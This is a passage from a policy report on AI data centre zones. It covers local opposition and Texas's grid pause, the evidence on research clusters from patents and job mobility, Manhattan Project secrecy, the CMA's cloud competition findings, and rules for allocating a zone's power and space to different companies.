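Local governments have acted on this opposition. Bahar and Wright report that more than 100 communities have adopted moratoriums, and that state legislators filed over 300 data centre bills in the first six weeks of 2026. In March, two members of Congress proposed a national pause on large AI data centres. NCRC's *The Local Costs of the AI Boom* cites an estimate by Data Center Watch that opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between March and June 2025. Some of the delayed projects may still go ahead, and developers turned away by one county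 can apply in another.

On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centre connections to the state's main grid until the grid operator (ERCOT) and the state's utility regulator had audited every project in the queue. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that more than 1,800 projects were waiting to connect. The requests totalled 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, compared with the state's record peak demand of 91 GW.

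Developers had to disclose their owners, tax breaks, power supply, water use and plans to limit noise. These disclosures could expose speculative projects, but National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* notes that the state published no standard for passing the audit. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) adds that the order may not cover sites that generate all their own power or lie outside ERCOT's territory. Developers therefore had a reason to build private gas plants, which could reduce demand on the grid but worsen local air pollution.

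In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. On 3 November he lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to stop approvals until legislators passed new laws. The environmental regulator resumed its reviews later that month, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. It has since issued an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

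The regulator's decision restarted environmental permits but not grid connections. ERCOT plans to report its full findings on 10 December, and Hinojosa takes office in January, so developers could face a second pause within weeks.

Chen and colleagues had thought Texas could absorb new data centres unusually well, partly because of its efficient process for connecting them. The pause suggests that a place with plenty of energy can still lose political support for data centres, which is a risk for any developer that puts most of its computing in one state.

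### Who bears the costs of a cluster

Clustering data centres spares other places the noise, traffic and loss of land. JLARC concluded that data centres are largely incompatible with housing, yet a third of Virginia's are near homes, partly because local officials zoned land beside houses for industry or granted exceptions. A planned zone with a wide buffer could affect fewer people than the same buildings scattered across many counties.

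JLARC found that the industry's other local effects were fairly small. Most data centres used no more water than a large office building, and backup generators produced less than 4% of Northern Virginia's nitrogen oxide emissions. Those findings don't apply to a campus that runs its own gas plant all day, and several such plants in one valley could affect everyone who lives there.

Power costs spread much further than noise. A family in Pennsylvania may pay more for electricity because of demand in Virginia, since both states are in PJM's region, but it gets none of Loudoun County's property tax. Clustering therefore keeps the nuisance away from most places, but they still share the cost of new power plants. A state can correct part of this by charging data centres for the grid investment they cause. Virginia's new tax also helps a little because the money goes into the state's general budget,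 but people in Pennsylvania don't benefit from it.

Researchers haven't established whether the tenth data centre in a county does more harm than the first. It may add less noise and need fewer new roads if it is built near the other nine, but it may also raise electricity demand enough that the utility has to build a new power plant.

A remote rural zone is the hardest to justify by its local benefits. Its residents would live with the buildings and gain few lasting jobs, so whether they benefited overall would depend on property tax revenue. Some localities in Virginia have already sharply cut their tax rates on computer equipment to attract data centres. A rural county that did the same could forgo most of that revenue.

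## Researchers and competition: patent data, closed laboratories and market inquiries

A data centre on its own brings few lasting jobs to a rural county. A zone that also attracted researchers might do more for the area, because researchers exchange ideas, change employers and start companies. Security officials might instead want researchers in one place to keep their ideas from getting out. The evidence on both effects comes mainly from patents, job records and the secret towns of the Second World War.

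### What patents show about research clusters

*The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) provides an influential estimate of what researchers gain from working near each other. It follows 109,846 American inventors through patents filed between 1971 and 2007, and defines a cluster as the inventors who work in the same field and city. The ten largest clusters had 69% of the country's inventors in computer science, 77% in semiconductors and 59% in biology.

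The main analysis compares each inventor's output when her cluster was larger and when it was smaller, which controls for lasting differences in talent. Inventors produced about 0.07% more patents when their cluster was 1% larger (an elasticity of 0.0676).

- If the cluster doubles in size, each inventor produces about 5% more patents (2^0.0676 = 1.048).
- If it grows tenfold, each produces about 17% more.
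- If an inventor leaves a cluster of 10,000 for one of 100, her output falls by about 27%.

If a government moves 100 researchers from a cluster of 10,000 to a new zone, the group loses the output of about 27 people. The 9,900 who stay lose the output of about 7 more, because their cluster has shrunk by 1%. The total loss is about 0.3% of what the 10,000 were producing. This is small for a country but significant for the firm that employed the 100, which would want a good reason to move them.

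### Errors in the estimate

These figures are based on the assumption that the larger cluster caused the extra patents. But inventors might move to large clusters just as their careers are taking off, or a local subsidy might attract inventors and also pay for more research. Moretti ran two further tests to rule out these explanations. In a comment accepted by the *American Economic Review*, Wiebe (2026) found a serious mistake in each test.

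One test, an event study, was meant to compare inventors' output before and after they moved to another city. Wiebe points out that the test didn't use the change in cluster size that came with each move. When he included that change, he found no effect.

The other test used an instrumental variable, a method that relies only on changes in cluster size that have an outside cause. For example, if a company hires more inventors in other cities, its local office may well be growing too, for reasons unrelated to local subsidies. But the code didn't sort the data by city, so it subtracted one city's figure from another's instead of subtracting each city's earlier figure from its later one. With the code corrected, the estimate is no longer statistically significant.

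This leaves a positive correlation that may or may not be causal. Clusters could still have a real effect, because the data record some moves wrongly and those errors could hide it.

Wiebe's post *Moretti replication published in AER* describes eight smaller problems. The most interesting one concerns patent quality, which economists often measure by how many later patents cite a patent. The original code added 0.00001 to each citation count before taking the logarithm, because zero has no logarithm. This made going from no citations to one count almost 17 times as much as going from one to two. When Wiebe added 1 instead, the effect of cluster size on quality changed from positive to negative. Large clusters may produce more patents but of lower quality, perhaps because big companies file some of them mainly for use in lawsuits.

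Some corrections support the case for clusters. The relationship between cluster size and output is much stronger in large clusters than in small ones. Moretti estimated that spreading inventors evenly across cities would cut the number of American patents by about 11%. Wiebe's correction roughly triples that loss, although it returns to about the original figure once he adjusts for quality. Both estimates depend on the correlation between cluster size and output being causal.

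One piece of Moretti's evidence isn't on Wiebe's list. Kodak's collapse after 1996 roughly halved the high-tech cluster in Rochester, New York, and the productivity of inventors there outside Kodak and photography fell about 21% relative to inventors elsewhere. If the smaller cluster explained the whole drop, the exponent would be about 0.34, five times the main estimate. It seems more likely that Rochester's decline also hurt its inventors in other ways, for instance by weakening local firms and universities.

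Later research doesn't necessarily provide independent support for Moretti's conclusion. *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters*, for example, cites it in its introduction as an established fact. A gain of the size he estimated is plausible, but a government shouldn't base a decision to create a research zone on it. His data end in 2007, and patents are a poor measure of frontier AI research because companies now keep much of it secret.

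### Where AI researchers work

AI talent in the United States is concentrated in a few expensive cities. In 2024 the investment firm SignalFire estimated that Silicon Valley had 35% of the country's AI engineers and Seattle 23%, according to GeekWire. New York came third with 10%. Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention generative AI jobs will continue to cluster* found that ten metropolitan areas accounted for over 60% of generative AI job postings in the year to July 2023, and the San Francisco Bay Area alone for nearly a quarter.

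More recent figures measure other things. CBRE's *Which markets have the most tech talent* reports that 26% of the Bay Area's tech workers had specialist AI skills in June 2026, compared with 20% in Seattle and 17% in Boston, New York and Austin. These percentages don't show how much of the country's AI talent works in each city. *Unicorn Market Cap 2026* (Gil, 2026) reports that 91% of the world's private AI company value is within an hour of San Francisco. A few very valuable companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, can account for a share that large while employing far less than 91% of researchers.

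Outside the United States, talent is more spread out. *Talent in, talent out*, a report by the think tank interface based on 1.6 million AI professionals, finds that Germany and the Netherlands have the highest concentrations in the EU. The United States and India have the largest total numbers, though the data exclude China's domestic workforce. Among Americans who changed jobs, the share who went abroad rose from just under 3% in 2021 to nearly 6% in 2025. None of these sources suggests that AI workers move towards data centres.

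No frontier developer is known to have moved its main research team to an AI zone. Researchers don't need to live near the chips. Those who moved to a remote zone would have to move again to change employers, and their partners might struggle to find work. The firm would probably have to pay them more, but the zone's subsidies would go to power and buildings.

Governments can move researchers by moving their laboratories. Japan relocated dozens of national research institutes to the new city of Tsukuba, mostly in the 1970s. But the Japanese government employed those scientists, and a government that wanted to move the staff of OpenAI or Google DeepMind would have to persuade the company first and then its employees.

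### Job changes spread ideas and secrets

Knowledge seems to spread more easily over short distances. In 1993 Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson found that patents cited earlier patents from the same metropolitan area more often than expected by chance, even after excluding companies' citations of their own patents. People also take what they know with them when they change jobs.

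California generally refuses to enforce non-compete agreements, contracts that stop employees from leaving to join a rival. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this helped Silicon Valley overtake the computer industry around Boston. Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested part of this argument in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006) and found that college-educated men in the valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in comparable clusters outside California. Workers in other Californian industries didn't move more often than their counterparts in other states, although the same law covered them, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

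Michigan provides a cleaner test because it began to allow non-compete agreements apparently by accident, when legislators rewrote its competition law in 1985. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in 2009 that inventors there then changed jobs about 8% less than inventors in other states that didn't enforce the agreements. Mobility fell most for people with narrow technical specialities, which many AI researchers have.

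Researchers can start companies more easily when they are free to leave their employers and stay in the industry. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and there might be one fewer frontier developer today if their contracts had barred them from working in the field.

It also makes theft easier to disguise as an ordinary job change. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, accused a former engineer of downloading about 14,000 files before he founded a start-up that Uber bought. Uber settled in 2018 with shares worth about $245 million. In January 2026 a jury convicted another former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing AI trade secrets while he was secretly working with companies in China. Waymo and Uber were neighbours, but a thief doesn't need the recipient nearby. Ding copied the files to a personal online account.

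An engineer who has seen an experiment fail can save her next employer months of work without taking any documents, and courts find it hard to distinguish that experience from a trade secret.

An employer can limit the risk by telling fewer people. If 50 people know an important idea and each has a 5% chance of joining a rival this year, there is a 92% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.95^50). If only 10 people know it, the chance falls to 40%. But then 40 fewer people can find the idea's flaws or build on it. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, took this approach to an extreme.

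### The closed towns of the Manhattan Project

From 1942 the US Army built three secret communities to develop atomic bombs. Scientists designed the bombs at Los Alamos, New Mexico, while plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium and reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. The Army removed existing residents, fenced the sites and controlled entry. At Los Alamos, censors read the mail, and everyone used the same post office box in Santa Fe as their address.

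General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, also divided it into compartments, so that people learned only what their own work required. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Most workers at Oak Ridge didn't know what they were making until the government announced the bombing of Hiroshima that August.

This secrecy largely worked. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, yet there is no sign that Germany or Japan understood what it was doing. The project also moved quickly. The laboratory at Los Alamos opened in spring 1943 and tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945.

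Isolation probably contributed to that speed by bringing the leading physicists and engineers together in one place. Rules against sharing information between groups could have slowed them down, but J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, persuaded Groves to relax them within Los Alamos, which stayed closed to outsiders. Scientists with the right badge could attend a weekly colloquium on problems from across the laboratory.

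That arrangement was of great help to spies who were already inside. At least four people at Los Alamos gave information to the Soviet Union:

- Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team, worked on the theory of the plutonium bomb and passed on a detailed description of it.
- Theodore Hall, who joined the laboratory as an 18-year-old physicist, independently described the same design.
- David Greenglass, an Army machinist, supplied rough sketches of parts he had helped to make.
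- Oscar Seborer, an Army engineer whom historians publicly identified only in 2019, worked on the bomb's electronics. What he passed on remains largely unknown.

The difference between Fuchs and Greenglass suggests that compartmentalization worked to some extent. It couldn't stop Fuchs, because his job required him to understand the bomb, but Greenglass knew little physics and saw only part of the design, so he had much less to give away.

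Vetting failed as well. The Americans relied on Britain's assurance that Fuchs was safe, although he had been active in the German Communist Party. He handed documents to a courier in Santa Fe in 1945, which a fence could not have prevented because staff could leave for errands. He confessed only in January 1950, five months after the Soviet Union tested a bomb closely modelled on the American one. Historians generally think the spying saved Soviet scientists a year or two, but that they would have built a bomb without it.

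### What secrecy hid at Hanford

Hanford's plants dissolved used reactor fuel in acid to extract plutonium, which released radioactive iodine into the air. The iodine settled on pasture, cows ate the grass, and people drank the milk. Children were at the greatest risk because iodine collects in the thyroid gland, and children's thyroids are small.

A later government-funded reconstruction estimated that Hanford released about 740,000 curies of iodine-131, most of it before 1948. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released about 15 curies. In December 1949, Hanford deliberately released roughly 8,000 curies in a secret experiment called the Green Run, apparently to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants.

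Staff at Hanford measured contamination on nearby land at the time, but the government didn't warn residents. Most of them learned of the releases in February 1986, four decades after the largest ones, when the Department of Energy published about 19,000 pages of records under pressure from journalists and local campaigners.

The harm from the iodine is harder to measure. The Hanford Thyroid Disease Study, published in 2002, examined more than 3,400 people exposed as children and found no more thyroid disease in those with higher estimated doses. The estimates were uncertain because they depended on how much milk people remembered drinking half a century earlier. Secrecy made that problem worse. If people had known about the iodine in 1945, doctors could have begun keeping records, and residents could have switched to milk from elsewhere.

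Hanford had to keep some information secret because an enemy could have used the iodine figures to estimate how much plutonium it was producing. That reason weakened with time, and it never required the government to withhold a warning about milk. IFP's proposal to classify some AI projects carries a similar risk of hiding pollution from the public, though satellites can now measure a large gas plant's exhaust.

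### How AI companies differ

The comparison with private AI developers is loose. The wartime government was the project's only customer and, in effect, its only employer. Soldiers at Los Alamos couldn't resign, and civilians who left had no competing bomb project to join. An AI researcher may receive several job offers a year, and her employer has to sell products and keep its customers satisfied. A company that read its researchers' letters and confined them to a desert town would soon lose most of them.

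A stolen model is also useful sooner than a stolen bomb design was. The Soviet Union still needed reactors, uranium and thousands of workers, and it tested a bomb four years after Fuchs's main report. Someone with a model's weights and enough chips could be running it within days. A modern thief can also send files over a network, whereas Fuchs had to meet a courier, so a fence offers less protection now than it did in 1945.

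The need to vet insiders carries over best to AI, because the people who understand a model well enough to improve it could also give away the most. A closed town might make them easier to watch, but Los Alamos had guards, censors and a fence and caught none of its four known spies during the war.

### What cloud inquiries found

A closed research town would also make it harder for new companies to hire experienced staff. But for most of them, the more immediate obstacle is getting enough computing power, which they usually rent from cloud companies.

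Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the cloud market for almost two years and concluded in July 2025 that competition wasn't working well (*Summary of final decision*, 2025). Microsoft and Amazon's AWS each had 30% to 40% of sales of basic cloud infrastructure in Britain and the European Economic Area in 2024. Google was third with 5% to 10%. For several years Microsoft and AWS had earned returns well above their cost of capital. The CMA calculated, as an illustration, that prices 5% above a competitive level would cost British customers about £500 million a year.

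The decision doesn't discuss AI zones, but its list of barriers helps to show what a zone could change.

| Barrier the CMA found | Could a zone reduce it? |
|---|---|
| Huge investment in data centres and equipment that a company can't recover if it leaves | Partly: land and power come sooner, but the company still has to buy chips |
| Lower average costs for larger providers | Only if small companies can share a site's power and cooling |
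| Customers' preference for a wide range of services | No |
| Fees and technical work involved in moving to another provider | Only through conditions in the lease |

Fewer than 1% of customers switch provider each year. A new company in a zone could therefore have cheap power and a good service and still struggle to win customers who already use AWS.

Companies that build AI models may be easier to win as customers, because they mostly want a lot of processing power rather than hundreds of different services. In 2025 the CMA found that only a small number of customers, mainly AI developers, were renting infrastructure based on AI chips. This infrastructure was not a substitute for ordinary cloud services, so it had little effect on competition in the wider market. A zone full of AI chips could therefore help a model developer without lowering the price a hospital pays to store its records.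 The CMA expected AI to become more important to customers' choices, so this finding may not hold for long.

The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the CMA impose binding rules on them. The CMA's board chose a softer approach. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), both companies agreed in March to waive data transfer fees for customers who switch provider, for at least 180 days. They also agreed to lower fees for customers who use several clouds and to offer direct links between their data centres. Mark Boost, who runs the smaller British provider Civo, called in Computer Weekly for enforceable measures as well.

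By October the CMA thought the two companies had taken material steps but could do more. It has kept a formal cloud investigation under review, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*. In November it began collecting evidence on two tools that affect how easily software runs across different clouds (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026).

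The European Union seems likely to go further. In June 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that the cloud services AWS and Microsoft Azure should fall under its Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest technology platforms treat customers and rivals. According to Trading Center's *Amazon e Microsoft, Reuters anticipa nuovi vincoli UE*, Reuters reported on 30 November that the Commission was preparing to confirm this view. The Commission had not formally done so. Once it did, the companies would have six months to comply. Like the main duties on AI developers, these rules would apply to a company wherever its data centres are.

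### Who occupies the zones

Whether a zone helps smaller companies or larger ones depends on who owns the site, who runs the chips and who uses them.

| Project | Site developer | Announced operators or users |
|---|---|---|
| Lanarkshire, Scotland | DataVita | CoreWeave |
| Newport, South Wales | Vantage | Nebius |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | None named by July 2026 |
| Abu Dhabi, first phase | G42 | OpenAI and Oracle |
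| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | Huawei |

The two British projects offer the best evidence that zones can help newer companies. CoreWeave and Nebius both specialise in renting out AI chips, and neither is among the five companies that own 71% of the world's AI compute. But they often rent to companies in that group. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and in 2025 Nebius signed a contract with Microsoft worth at least $17 billion. A data centre run by a newer company may therefore not provide more computing for new developers, though the customers in Lanarkshire and Newport may be different.

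The other projects look less open. Oracle is one of the five, and OpenAI is already among the largest users of compute. Brookfield is a new chip owner, but it is a very large investor that might lease the whole site to one established company.

The size of the zones is a further obstacle for start-ups. A start-up that needs 1,000 H100s needs about 1 MW of power, while Britain's zones are meant to reach at least 500 MW. The start-up can't lease a site that large, so it benefits only if the tenant is willing to rent it a small part of the site.

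An example shows how much the choice of tenant can matter. Suppose a country has 10 GW of AI compute, of which five large companies own 7.1 GW, or 71%, and the government creates a 1 GW zone.

- If smaller companies get all of it, the five companies' share falls to 65%.
- If it is divided in line with existing shares, theirs stays at 71%.
- If the five get all of it, their share rises to 74%.

Priority in the grid queue can have the same effect without anyone noticing. If the zone's large tenant takes the place of smaller companies that would have built that gigawatt elsewhere, the five companies have 74% instead of 65%. Those smaller companies would also find the wait harder to afford. In its published terms for the zones, the British government doesn't say how it will protect smaller rivals elsewhere in the queue.

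### Public compute

A government can also buy chips itself and share them with universities and small companies. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips roughly comparable to H100s. It is useful for academic research, but it has less than 0.4% of the compute at Colossus 2, which is too little to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

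If the government reserved 5% of a 500 MW site in a zone, the 25 MW would support about 25,000 H100s, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI has. The power and buildings would cost less than the chips. At IFP's price of $45,000 per H100, the whole installation would cost about $1.1 billion, and the government would have to replace the chips every few years. Without that money, the reserved space might go unused.

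Sharing a site with university researchers and start-ups also makes it harder to protect, because they bring many more users, some with weak security. The government would have to plan separate buildings and networks for them before construction.

### Rules for allocating power and space

Governments' control over who benefits is greatest before they promise a connection or sign a lease. Several rules could change who benefits, though companies can get around each of them.

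| Rule | Intended effect | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Open tender with published criteria | Smaller companies can compete, and losers can see why they lost | Criteria that demand past projects, as the US Air Force's did, or the highest bid favour large companies |
| Limit on any one user's share | No single company takes the whole site | One company rents through several landlords |
| Reserved capacity for small companies or public research | New developers get access to chips | They can't afford the chips, or the landlord charges too much |
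| Use it or lose it | Unused power returns to others | A tenant installs old chips to look busy |
| No fees for moving data out | Customers can leave if they find a better offer | Software written for one type of chip won't run well on another |
| Protection for projects already in the queue | Rivals don't lose their place to the zone | Speculative projects keep places they won't use |

The limit on shares should apply to the companies that use the computing as well as those that own the building. Otherwise Microsoft, for example, could rent most of a zone's computing from three cloud companies without breaking the rule. The government would need tenants to disclose their largest customers, at least in confidence. The same records would help inspectors find out which developers train models there.

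Use-it-or-lose-it terms work best with dates and quantities. A tenant with a 500 MW allocation might have to draw 100 MW by the end of its second year and 300 MW by the end of its fourth. If it had reached only 180 MW by then, it would keep that much and give up the other 320 MW. Airports have long used a similar rule, under which an airline generally has to use a landing slot at least 80% of the time to keep it. Airlines have sometimes flown nearly empty planes to avoid losing slots. A data centre tenant could likewise run its chips on pointless work to keep out a rival, but doing so at 300 MW would be expensive.

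These terms may also make it harder for smaller companies to borrow, because they could lose their connection if they are delayed, a loss that Amazon or Microsoft could absorb. A government could allow extra time when the grid company or a supplier caused the delay, but not when the tenant hadn't ordered any equipment.

Open tenders are the easiest rule to adopt, and the CMA made the related suggestion that the government keep monitoring how public bodies buy cloud services. But a tender for a single 500 MW site will still have one winner. Dividing the site into five lots of 100 MW would let more companies bid, though it would duplicate some equipment and make the site harder to secure. A company that needs the full 500 MW for one training run would have to win all five lots or build elsewhere, so a government that wants both frontier training and new entrants may need separate sites for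 them.
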